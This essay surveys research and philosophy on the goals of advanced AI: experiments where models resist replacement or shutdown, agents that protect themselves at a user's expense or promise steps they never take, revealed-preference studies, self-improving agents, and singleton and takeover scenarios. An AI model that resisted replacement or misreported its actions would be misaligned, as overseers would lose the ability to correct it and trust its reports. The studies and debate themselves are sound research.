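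The models may have been arguing for whatever role they had, as a lawyer argues for either side, in which case their answers would not reveal which side they wanted to win. When Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders, their judgements agreed much better with those they made as the replacement than with those they made as the system in use. So the models were mainly biased when defending the old system. Playing the role of a system under threat could still explain this. It might also explain why longer reasoning reduced the bias, since it gives a model more chance to notice the inconsistency. If the models had been working out that survival was useful for their goals, more reasoning might have increased the bias instead. But a model that reasons for longer may also be more likely to realise that it is taking a test, which could reduce the bias too.

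When models kept their real names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement 89% of the time but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every replacement at least half the time, including some that scored lower than it did. An agent that wanted more intelligence in the world would not choose a less capable successor, so Claude's willingness looks more like deference.

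Autonomous agents show similar variation. In *SurvAIval* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a simulated person give an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to report its own mistake or hand its work to a replacement. Across 142 scenarios and 15 models, the agents protected themselves at that person's expense in 26.4% of cases. Some promised to take a step but never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 64%, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. If the drive to protect oneself inevitably grew with intelligence, the rate would not have fallen so far from the older model to the newer one.

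These rates don't show why the agents protect themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment that threatened 16 models with shutdown, and notes that a model could preserve its goal only by doing something harmful. The models may have been trying to solve the immediate problem, and they sometimes argued that they were valuable to the organisation. The review concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

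One such pattern could come from human writing. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which models sought energy and acted to survive without being told to. Some put themselves first, while others shared resources or prioritized reproducing. The study suggests that models pick up such habits from human text, which is full of reasoning about survival. A model might then defend itself because a character in its position would, even if survival is not one of its own goals.

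It is also unclear what a model would count as itself. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models favour whichever model they believe they are. If telling a model that it has a different name changes what it protects, its goal does not seem to be the survival of one particular system. But it could still have a general wish to survive and be mistaken about which model it is, and the study found signs of a preference for "me" before the model had been given any name.

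### What models do with free time

How an agent uses its spare time might reveal more than its answers to questions about shutdown. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that they had free time and could do whatever they liked. When the models could only write, 84% of their essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. The models differed more when they had access to a computer and the web. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more with their time.

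These activities do not look much like seeking power, but each session lasted at most ten turns inside an isolated computing environment, so there was little power to seek. An agent that wanted power might have acted the same way.

Wang and colleagues also made models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. For example, a model could alphabetize either 40 words or 80. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks like this than for creative ones like inventing metaphors. Nearly all of them also preferred questions that called for the kind of thing they wrote in their free time over questions real people had asked. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that models' choices predict their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences do.

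Wang and colleagues argue that developers did not train for many of these preferences, since companies want models that will do tedious work. If so, a model can acquire preferences that nobody chose and that do not obviously help it survive or gain power. The orthogonality thesis would predict this, and it seems to count against Land's claim that the convergent drives are the only real purposes. But a preference for familiar kinds of writing might be closer to a habit, like the scratching of Allport's rats, than to a final goal.

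### What self-improving systems optimise

Today's self-improving systems provide even less evidence about final goals, because people decide what counts as an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on testing, whereas the original Gödel machine required proof (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues let its agents rewrite their own code, but not how the system maintains its archive or picks the parents of new agents.

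This design works best when the skills that earn a high score are also the skills an agent needs to modify itself. An agent that gets better at programming can use that ability on its own code, but getting better at translating poetry would not help it in the same way. *Hyperagents* addresses this by combining the part of an agent that does the task and the part that writes modifications into a single program that can edit both parts.

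Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how the system chooses which agents to develop. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it uses a measure based on clades, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 50% and its descendants never do better, while agent B scores 40% and its descendants reach 60%. A clade-based measure would favour B, even though A's own score is higher.

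This is a little closer to natural selection, which also favors organisms based on their descendants, but here the descendants still have to do well on a test that people chose. In the same way, a farmer who breeds cows for milk selects them based on their descendants, and the cows do not need to care about milk.

These systems show that an agent can keep getting more capable without wanting intelligence for its own sake. The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed parameters, so any preferences stored in them did not change during the experiment. Someone who saw only the rising scores might still think that the system had come to want intelligence.

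To learn what goal a self-improving agent would choose for itself, researchers would have to let it rewrite its measure of success as well as its code. As in Everitt and colleagues' models, the result would depend on whether the agent judged the new measure by its present goal or by the goal it would have afterwards. If Land is right, agents that start with many different measures would eventually replace them with measures of intelligence. But researchers would have to be careful with agents built from language models, because those models are trained on a lot of writing about what self-improving machines are supposed to want.

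## Shared values and concepts as what minds pass on

Some writers think a line of self-improving minds succeeds if later minds carry on the values and concepts of earlier ones, even if no individual lasts. Similarly, many parents would be delighted if their children were cleverer than they are and did work that nobody had heard of a generation earlier, as long as the children were still kind and honest.

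Later minds could carry on something of ours in at least three ways. They might share our concepts and so describe the world as we do. They might share our values and want the same things. Or they might recognise us as their ancestors and care about the connection. John David Pressman, who writes about AI online, repeats a saying that anything wanting to be considered our descendant had better regard us as its ancestor.

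Each of these can occur without the others. A doctor and a poisoner may have learned the same pharmacology. A medieval mother who blamed her child's fever on an imbalance of humours wanted the same thing as a modern mother who blames a virus. And people can feel a connection to the ancient Romans without believing in their gods or wanting to watch gladiators. A perfect copy of an agent has all its concepts and values, but a successor that differs from its maker may keep some and lose others.

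### Concepts that different models share

Most of the evidence is about concepts. Modern AI models turn each picture or piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Similar inputs usually get nearby points. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same representation of the world. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and the models are supposed to be recovering the reality behind them.

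Two models use their dimensions differently, so there is no point in comparing the numbers directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which things each model treats as similar. If f(x) is the embedding of x, the similarity of x and y is the inner product

K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩

For each picture, they listed its nearest neighbours according to each model and calculated the fraction that appeared on both lists. If each model lists ten neighbours for a picture of a beach, and three are on both lists, the alignment for that picture is 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over all the pictures.

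Among 78 vision models, those that could do a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and they did the same for the captions with a language model. The better the language model was at predicting text, the more these two sets of neighbours overlapped. The overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is well above the roughly 0.01 expected from picking ten neighbours at random from 1,000 pictures, but most of the neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

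"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that different neural networks will converge on similar representations, partly because few representations are good for many tasks at once. A model that only has to tell cats from dogs might get by with the shape of the ears, but it would need much more information to estimate distances and read road signs as well. Larger models are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions.

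Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which some models would have to converge. These models learn which things occur near each other, and their measure of similarity approaches the pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Suppose beaches and gulls each appear in 10% of scenes, and appear together in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1%. They appear together five times as often as that, so their PMI is log 5. A model that learns from photos and a model that learns from captions will both arrive at log 5, as long as every scene has its own photo and its own caption and neither leaves anything out.

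Real captions leave out a lot. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can express a belief in freedom of speech. When they used more detailed captions, the alignment improved, as we would expect if missing information was part of the problem.

Others question what the alignment means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but finds the comparison with Plato unmotivated. It objects that the supposed endpoint, a statistical model of reality, is not a representation, so representations could not converge on it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but doubts that the models and their capacity fully explain it, since a representation also depends on the input data. *The Concept of Representation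 in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that researchers often try to make AI systems resemble humans, which could produce convergence even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. They also doubt that a system that predicts protein structures would have much in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

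Most of this work is about recognising things rather than acting on them. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers had hardly explored whether models that predict the effects of actions also converge. To make plans, an agent needs concepts that help it predict those effects.

### Translating without a dictionary

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of shared concepts in text models. Its method translates one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

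You could match two maps of a city, drawn at different angles and without street names, by finding the same pattern of streets on both. Jha and colleagues' program, vec2vec, does something similar with embeddings. They gave it a million embeddings from each of two models, all of different passages. It learned to convert both kinds into a common form, and from that form into either model's embeddings. The translations had to look like genuine embeddings from the target model, keep the same distances from one another as the originals, and end up close to the originals when translated back.

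To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the nearest of 8,192 embeddings in the target model belonged to the same text. These are some of the success rates:

| Translation | Questions and Wikipedia answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to Granite | 99% | 98% | 51% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

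GTE and Stella are both based on an earlier model, BERT, and their embeddings of the questions and answers matched perfectly even without translation. The results for the other pairs are more impressive because their embeddings matched no better than chance before vec2vec translated them.

The program may have done so much worse on medical records because it had trained only on questions and Wikipedia answers. But its translations from GTR to E5 were about as close to their targets for the records as for the questions and answers. The records may be so alike that a small error can match a translation to the wrong patient. Jha and colleagues limit their claim to models trained on the same kind of data with the same objective, so they do not show that any two minds would be this easy to translate.

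### The same concepts with opposite values

Even if all minds ended up with the same concepts, they could still want different things. Suppose two agents use exactly the same embedding f, and each scores an outcome x by how far it lies in some direction w:

U₁(x) = ⟨w, f(x)⟩

U₂(x) = −⟨w, f(x)⟩

The two agents have a perfect alignment score of 1 because they agree about which things are similar, but they have opposite preferences. If w is the direction of human happiness, both agents understand happiness equally well, but one wants to make people happy and the other wants to make them suffer.

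Pressman thinks the convergence of concepts counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a human does from a petunia. But he concedes that models with the same picture of the universe can still have very different goals.

Personality seems to converge less than concepts do. In a discussion of Pressman's views, one participant cites someone at OpenAI as saying that repeating a model's training with a different random seed produces a slightly different personality. Another replies that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own behaviour, so it tends to reinforce whatever the model happened to do early on.

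Shared concepts might still make it easier to pass on values. Pressman suggests that evolution relied on this. Genes cannot contain a full definition of the taste of cold water, but if every human brain learns to represent tastes in much the same way, genes can attach a reward to roughly the right place. Someone building an AI system might similarly be able to point to its concept of kindness instead of defining kindness. They would still have to choose to do so, and they could use the same method to make the system value cruelty.

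### Whether losing one value loses them all

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that the future will be almost worthless unless it is shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to improve their morals. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange, nonhuman beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, but he thinks such a galaxy will come about only if something powerful wants it to.

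Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind that never got bored might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that valued feelings but did not care whether they were about anything real might feel that it had found the perfect lover without ever meeting anyone. A mind that did not value experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he is not sure this is possible. He claims that more than one such loss would be this disastrous, but not that every loss would be.

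Some critics reply that boredom, at least, will be present in future minds without anyone having to ensure it. One argues that any agent that does science or builds spaceships has to explore, because repeating the same thing is a common way to fail. Another expects competition to keep the world changing, so that minds will always have to learn.

Yudkowsky answers that most agents would explore only as much as exploring benefited them. Suppose an agent eats at a restaurant with an endless menu, and its enjoyment of an untried dish is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It has already found a dish worth 0.99. A new dish will be worth 0.5 on average, so the agent can expect to lose 0.49 tonight by trying one. The new dish has a 1% chance of being better, and then by only 0.005 on average, so trying it adds an expected 0.00005 to each later meal. Trying a new dish is therefore worthwhile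 only if more than 9,800 meals remain, and an agent with 9,000 dinners left will order the same dish every night for more than 24 years.

The critics are right that an agent would have to keep exploring in a world that keeps changing, such as one where the restaurant kept changing its recipes. But the agent would be exploring to find better dinners, whereas humans like variety for its own sake and would soon tire of the same dish.

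Some people would rather let the future go its own way. Yudkowsky replies that their openness to strange minds is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximizer does not have. In his view, valuable things appear because something that values them acts to create them. Evolution is an exception, since it produced love and music without valuing either, but it is a poor precedent for an agent that has precise goals and is good at achieving them.

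Not all values are fragile in this way. One philosopher compares an agent that wants at least one paperclip with one that wants as many as possible. The second agent's ideal future would fully satisfy the first. Someone who only wants to prevent suffering might also be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, since it would contain no suffering.

Yudkowsky sometimes sets a less demanding standard. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, he calls sympathy, boredom and consciousness the most important human qualities. He thinks that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value, but that we might want to befriend aliens who had evolved only these three. If so, a successor could lack many human values and still be worth having.

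### Pressman's estimate

Pressman starts from another of Yudkowsky's short standards, that a good future contains conscious beings who care about each other and are having fun. He then estimates how likely AI successors are to meet it.

The answer matters to him because he thinks some ways of replacing humanity are worse than others. He says deliberately causing our extinction would be an atrocity. But he imagines having to choose between two risks. One is a 15% chance of a disaster that kills most people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. The other is a 10% chance that a new species kills everyone and then fills the universe with lives 70% as valuable as our descendants' would have been. He would take the second risk, unless the new species were a paperclip maximizer.

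His estimate has six factors:

| Feature of the successors | Probability | Pressman's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% | Language models already seem to be aware of themselves |
| There is more than one of them | 90% | Hardly anyone expects to run a single giant AI |
| They care about each other | 99% | Minds that like having fun will want to have it together |
| They get bored | 90% | Agents need some way to stop repeating themselves |
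| They do not just seize control of their own reward | 80% | Developers have to solve this problem to make useful agents |
| They keep looking for new things to learn | 90% | The most successful agents so far do this |

The product is about 0.46. Pressman lowers it to one in three because there must be important features he has not listed. He also considers a feeling of free will, which he puts at 50%, but leaves it out because he does not think a valuable future needs it. Including it would have cut the product to 0.23.

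Some of Pressman's reasons are too weak to support the probabilities he gives. He is 99% confident that the successors would care about each other, yet he uses video games as an example of something people happily do alone for hours. An agent could stop repeating itself by alternating between two experiences forever. Pressman partly allows for this by giving boredom only 90%, because some kinds of it would be worthless to us. A commenter adds that an AI system that does not value its own consciousness might later get rid of it.

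Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the features are independent, or if each probability already assumes that the earlier features are present. Otherwise, the chance that all six features are present could be anywhere from 29% to 80%. It would be 29% if no two failures occurred together, because the chances of failure add up to 71%, and 80% if the failures overlapped as much as possible. Some overlap seems likely, because a training method that produces one humanlike feature may well produce others. So 0.46 may be too low on Pressman's own numbers, before any deduction for missing features.

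The same problem affects his estimate of the worst case much more. He multiplies the chances that each feature is absent, gets about 0.0000004, and concludes that the classic paperclip scenario is negligible. But a solitary mind has no others to care about, so two of the features are always absent together, and correcting this alone makes the result a hundred times larger. If all the features were absent for the same reason, such as a company building a crude optimiser with nothing humanlike about it, the chance could be as high as 10%.

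A more basic problem is that the list describes how a mind works more than what it wants. One commenter points out that a paperclip maximizer could have the features on the list. It could be conscious, run as many cooperating copies, avoid getting stuck in loops, insist on real paperclips instead of pictures of them, and keep learning about metal.

Pressman's figure of 0.46 is the probability that every feature on the list is present. How good we should expect the future to be also depends on how much value survives the loss of one feature. If each of the six features contributed a sixth of the value, we could expect 88% of the value on average. If consciousness were indispensable and the other five features each contributed a fifth, we could expect about 72%, assuming independence. The choice between these rules changes the estimate more than becoming certain of any one feature would, since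 that would raise 0.46 to 0.58 at most.

The middle figure seems closest to the truth. If nobody is conscious, it is hard to see who the future would be good for. But a mind that spent a billion years composing and enjoying music would not be worthless just because it was alone.

### Negarestani on giving reasons

Yudkowsky and Pressman both treat it as an open question whether an intelligent mind will share anything with us. Reza Negarestani thinks that intelligence already involves something shared. His essay in Triple Ampersand is an attack on Nick Land, for whom intelligence is the goal that outlasts all others. The argument goes roughly like this:

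1. Rational thought is a practice with norms, which means that others can check whether a claim is correct.
2. Winning a competition does not make a claim correct.
3. Even deception depends on norms, because nobody can cheat at a game without rules.
4. Rational thought is therefore a matter of giving reasons, answering criticism and revising one's commitments, and cannot be reduced to defeating rivals.

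The second premise is hard to deny. If a company adds up its accounts wrongly and then drives all its competitors out of business, the sum is still wrong. Negarestani also denies that selection always rewards aggression. People can redesign the environments in which they compete, and two organisations can come to depend on each other so heavily that attacking would be irrational for either.

The third premise is weaker. A stick insect fools birds even though it has no rules to break. Negarestani grants that hunting and being hunted probably helped produce our mental abilities, so he needs a narrower sense of deception, one limited to acts such as lying or faking a proof.

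Negarestani rejects both the worship of human nature and the wish to destroy it. He uses "the inhuman" to mean the human ability to revise what being human involves. If he is right, minds can pass on a way of thinking without a fixed set of values. Later minds could then differ from us as much as modern physicists differ from Newton, who was wrong about space and time but, like them, tested his theories against observations.

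Minds can share this practice and still have terrible goals. Two paperclip maximizers could check each other's proofs, admit their mistakes and publish all their results, then turn a city into wire. Negarestani might answer that they also owe reasons to the people who live there. But a maximizer will see the residents' objection that they want to live as a reason to stop only if it already cares what they want.

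A system might also predict and plan extremely well without being accountable to anyone. Negarestani could refuse to call it rational, but Bostrom would still call it intelligent, and it would be no less dangerous. Negarestani's argument is much stronger as an objection to Land's tendency to treat winning as a justification than as a reason to expect later minds to care about us.

### Petersen's route from complex goals to ethics

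In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to derive ethics from intelligence. He starts from the point, which Bostrom accepts, that most goals are too complicated to program in full. Even a paperclip maximizer would have to learn for itself what counts as a paperclip.

Petersen traces to Hume an old argument that nobody can learn a final goal. If an agent changes its goal to meet some standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has not learned anything. Petersen replies that people often begin with a vague goal and work out what it involves. When Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money in *A Christmas Carol*, he seems to have learned something about what is worth wanting. Petersen thinks the standard in such cases is coherence. People adjust their beliefs and goals until they fit together,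 and any of them can be revised.

From there, the argument has six steps:

1. An agent with a complex final goal has to work out what the goal means by looking for coherence.
2. A coherent agent's goals have to fit with those of its future selves.
3. For software, there is no sharp line between a future self and any other successor that carries on the same goal.
4. The same connection runs backwards, so the agent has to consider what its human makers wanted.
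5. Its makers are connected to other people in the same way, so it has to consider what everyone wants.
6. Looking for coherence among everyone's goals is ethical reasoning, or something very close to it.

To support the second step, Petersen borrows an example from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Sharon Street. Hortense does not care at all about pain on future Tuesdays, so she schedules a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. But she knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

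If the argument works, even a paperclip maximizer might turn out to be friendly. It would ask why its makers wanted paperclips and realise that they wanted useful ones. Paperclips are only useful if there are people with papers to hold together.

The fourth step is the least convincing. An agent wants its successors to share its goal because they will then act on it. It has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Children of strict parents, for example, often know what their parents wanted for them and do something else.

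Petersen can reply that the agent does not yet know what its own goal means, and that its makers' intentions are good evidence of what it means. But they are good evidence only if the agent's goal is to do what its makers meant. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses Bostrom's example of an agent told to promote the values described in a sealed envelope. This agent has good reason to find out what the writer cares about, and to avoid doing harm in the meantime, but only because someone gave it that goal. An agent with a different vague goal might settle on whatever interpretation was easiest to satisfy. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing" and compares it to deciding that you never wanted the grapes you cannot reach.

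Coherence also leaves a lot undecided. Petersen mentions the possibility of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He also tells the story of Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision theory who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen makes up scores for three things Raiffa might have cared about, and shows that the answer depends on their weights:

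| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with equal weights | With weights of 5, 3 and 2 | With weights of 3, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Petersen thinks some ways of combining the scores really would have been better for Raiffa than others. But an agent reconciling the goals of billions of people would have a much harder time finding the right weights, and would have to decide how much weight to give a sadist's goals.

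Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%, because each step of his argument is plausible but all of them have to be right. Six independent steps that were each 82% likely would give the same figure. He also admits that the argument does not cover goals simple enough to program, such as making as many objects as possible with a precisely specified shape, size and alloy.

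By 2020 he was calling the argument "pretty cold" comfort. He proposed instead that designers give a system many simple rewards that together add up to a complex goal, much as evolution gave humans separate rewards for eating, having sex and caring for children. This plan for building good values into a successor would be unnecessary if intelligence were sure to supply them.

### Living with minds that want other things

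If later minds may not share our values, it matters how we and they would treat each other. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a human sect whose members are kind, honest and law-abiding, and who spend nearly all their spare money on paperclips, which they stack neatly in their gardens. Most people in a liberal society would consider this the sect's own business, like collecting stamps or watching trashy television.

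People who worry about a paperclip maximizer worry that it might kill everyone and take their property, and also that it might use its own resources on something worthless. Carlsmith thinks the first would justify fighting it, much as people may fight an invader, but that a difference in tastes would not. Being "nice", in his sense, includes giving some weight to what others want because they want it. A nice agent that woke up among peaceful aliens who loved paperclips would mostly leave them alone, even if it was strong enough to replace their factories with something it liked better.

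This makes value less fragile. A successor with very different tastes might still leave us room to live by our own values, so a little niceness could preserve much of what we value. Yudkowsky agrees that humans can be nice in this way, but he does not expect AI systems to be nice by default.

Carlsmith would not tolerate slavery or the torture of sentient beings, even on an agent's own property. He also admits that it is hard to say where one agent's property ends, or when it is fair to tax a rich paperclip-maker to help poor staple-makers. But he thinks tolerance should extend to some AI systems. Under Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, only humans would have a say in what a superintelligence does. Carlsmith argues that if we already share the world with AI systems whose interests matter morally, they should plausibly have a say too. Excluding them just because they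 are not human would be prejudice, and if having different values were a reason to exclude them, it would be a reason to exclude many humans as well.

Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip sect's members work hard, cheat nobody and make everyone else richer, until they own most of the future's resources. Everyone else still has plenty of room to live as they like, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but nobody would have been robbed or murdered, and he thinks we should not respond to it as we would to an invasion.

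We might try to prevent such an outcome by choosing the values of later minds ourselves. In an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, Carlsmith considers whether this would be a kind of tyranny. Lewis imagined a generation with enough power to decide what all later generations would value. He contrasted old birds teaching young birds to fly with a poultry-keeper who raises birds for his own purposes. A Roman father who tells his son that it is noble to die for Rome is like the old birds if he believes it, but like the poultry-keeper if he says it only because Rome needs soldiers.

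Lewis thought the difference depended on an objective moral law that binds both teachers and pupils. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but many people who work on AI alignment do not believe in such a law. They also cannot avoid the problem by leaving an AI system's values alone, because training will give it some values whether or not anyone chooses them carefully.

Part of Lewis's contrast still holds even if there is no moral law. A company might train an AI system to be honest because its staff try to be honest, or train it to love the company's products because that is good for sales. If the system later became clever enough to find out how it got its values, it would have much more reason to think of the staff as its ancestors in the first case than in the second.

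## The long-run future under each final goal

An honest AI system trained this year may have successors a million years from now. Their behavior will depend on their final goal and on whether they have rivals. A singleton, which has no rivals, can shape the future however it wants for as long as it keeps the same goal. Agents that face lasting competition can do only what doesn't leave them too far behind their rivals.

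| Final goal | With a singleton | With lasting competition |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary goal, such as paperclips | Most reachable matter serves the goal | The goal lasts if the agent can postpone it or pursue it cheaply |
| Intelligence | Computers everywhere | Minds as clever as their circumstances reward |
| Power for itself | A hoard that nobody spends | Expansion and arms races |
| Survival or copying | Strong defences, or endless copies | Many kinds of replicator |
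| Shared values and concepts | Minds that earlier ones would recognise and care about | A share of the future, if such minds can defend it |

### What a singleton would do with the galaxies

A paperclip maximizer without rivals could reach a great many galaxies by sending out probes that copy themselves. According to Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, it would protect the probes' code against copying errors. If paperclips count wherever they are, the probes should hurry to the most distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of reach, but if only paperclips on Earth count, the probes should send matter back to Earth.

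A singleton that wants intelligence has to decide how large a mind to build. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so larger minds think more slowly. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), estimates that a mind the size of the Earth could think about as fast as a human. A mind built around a star might have one thought every few minutes, and one spanning two neighbouring stars would take years per thought. The singleton could build one vast, slow mind or a huge number of small, fast ones, and the goal of more intelligence does not determine which is better.

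A singleton that wanted power for itself would already have nearly all of it. Using a galaxy for one thing rules out using it for others, so the singleton might leave its galaxies alone, like the empowerment maximiser that stayed in the room with three doors. But stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, so the singleton might put them out to save it. A singleton that cared only about surviving would build defences and, if it counted a copy as itself, keep spare copies far apart. Beyond some point, more matter would hardly make it safer.

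If a singleton wanted later minds to carry on the values of earlier ones, the future could be very good, provided those values were good and it could correct its mistakes. A singleton founded in 1700 might have preserved slavery along with friendship.

### Whether a paperclip maximizer would create other minds

People usually imagine a universe of paperclips with nobody in it. One writer on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check computer systems, disagrees because paperclips cannot defend themselves. The argument has three steps:

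1. The maximizer cannot foresee every threat to its paperclips, so it needs flexible intelligence to deal with surprises.
2. Signals take years to travel between stars, so this intelligence has to be close to whatever it protects.
3. Minds in different places face different conditions and learn different things, so they become distinct individuals.

Trading companies already do something like the second step when they pay to put their computers near a stock exchange. If the argument is right, many final goals would lead to a universe full of varied minds. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has called the spread of intelligence through dumb matter the universe's "ultimate destiny".

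There could be many of these minds even if they took up very little of the matter. If one tonne of computers can guard a billion tonnes of paperclips, a maximizer that converted a planet the size of the Earth would still need about 6 trillion tonnes of computers.

Commenters doubted that this would be good news. One asked whether the minds would be conscious or have any fun, and preferred an empty universe to one full of minds constantly anxious about their jobs. Another pointed out that the maximizer might torment its guards if that made the paperclips safer. The writer replied that evolution was not guided by our values either, yet it produced us, and we matter. The writer also expects the main features of human experience to help any mind survive.

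But evolution could not plan, whereas a paperclip maximizer could inspect its guards, remove any interests that distracted them, and turn the guards into paperclips once the danger had passed. If it had no rivals, the main dangers would be events like exploding stars, which fairly simple machines might be able to handle. So the argument gives good reason to expect a spacefaring paperclip maximizer to build many minds, but little reason to expect those minds to have good lives.

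### A small cost in every period

Now suppose there are rivals. Two lineages of agents start out the same size. One puts everything into growth and grows 10% per period. The other spends a little on its final goal and grows 9.9%. After n periods, the second is (1.099/1.1)ⁿ times the size of the first:

| Periods | Size of the second lineage relative to the first |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
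| 10,000 | 0.01% |

The second lineage ends up about a ten-thousandth the size of the first, although it spent less than a thousandth of its resources in each period.

However, nothing could grow at this rate for 10,000 periods. At 10% per period, a single atom would become about 10⁸⁰ atoms, as many as the observable universe contains, in roughly 1,930 periods. By then the second lineage would still be 17% as large as the first. Its share could fall much further only if the first could take what the second already had.

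*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes a lineage that loses its resources and dies out from one that keeps them while its share of the total shrinks. Bostrom considers even the second outcome a disaster if the losers are the ones who enjoy their lives, because the winners will use up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to something better.

### Expanding first and spending later

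The second lineage could also have waited. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two civilisations starting to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand at almost full speed until no galaxies were left to claim, and only then start making people happy.

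Until then, the Eudaimonians' only extra burden would be carrying instructions for what to do later. A probe needs a huge amount of information about astronomy and engineering, so Shulman guessed that these instructions would add about a billionth to its memory and might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more than that gap.

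A larger delay would be much worse. Suppose the civilisations start 10 light-years apart, space is not expanding, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. If the slower civilisation travels at a fraction k of the faster one's speed, it gets a sphere with a radius of 10k/(1 − k²) light-years:

| How much slower | Radius of the slower civilisation's sphere |
|---|---|
| One part in a hundred | about 500 light-years |
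| One part in a million | about 5 million light-years |
| One part in a trillion | about 5 trillion light-years |

A sphere with a radius of 500 light-years is a small part of our galaxy. But no probe could travel 5 trillion light-years, since the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light-years out of reach. With a delay of one part in a trillion, the two civilisations would therefore divide the reachable universe almost equally.

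The economist Robin Hanson, who had warned that a race between colonists could burn up the "cosmic commons", agreed that a patient civilisation could do this, but said it would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Another commenter pointed out that the plan also requires that the Eudaimonians can defend the stars they settle. Otherwise they might have to devote all their resources to defence forever. This objection is more serious because a war over occupied galaxies might never end, unlike the race to settle empty ones.

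### Rivals that do not mind waste

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, describes Shulman's kind of reply in terms of the strategy-stealing assumption, a name from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategies work for others.

Locusts may be an exception. Suppose that burning a galaxy would get a probe to the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximizer and a civilisation that wanted happy people would both rather keep the galaxy, so they could agree not to burn any. Locusts would use a galaxy only to expand, so they would have no reason to agree. As the table shows, a consistent 1% advantage in speed could let them take nearly everything.

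Carlsmith lists other ways the assumption could fail. Some agents may refuse to lie or steal, and others may have to protect frail biological humans. An agent that doesn't care what its descendants value also doesn't have to use resources to make sure they share its goal.

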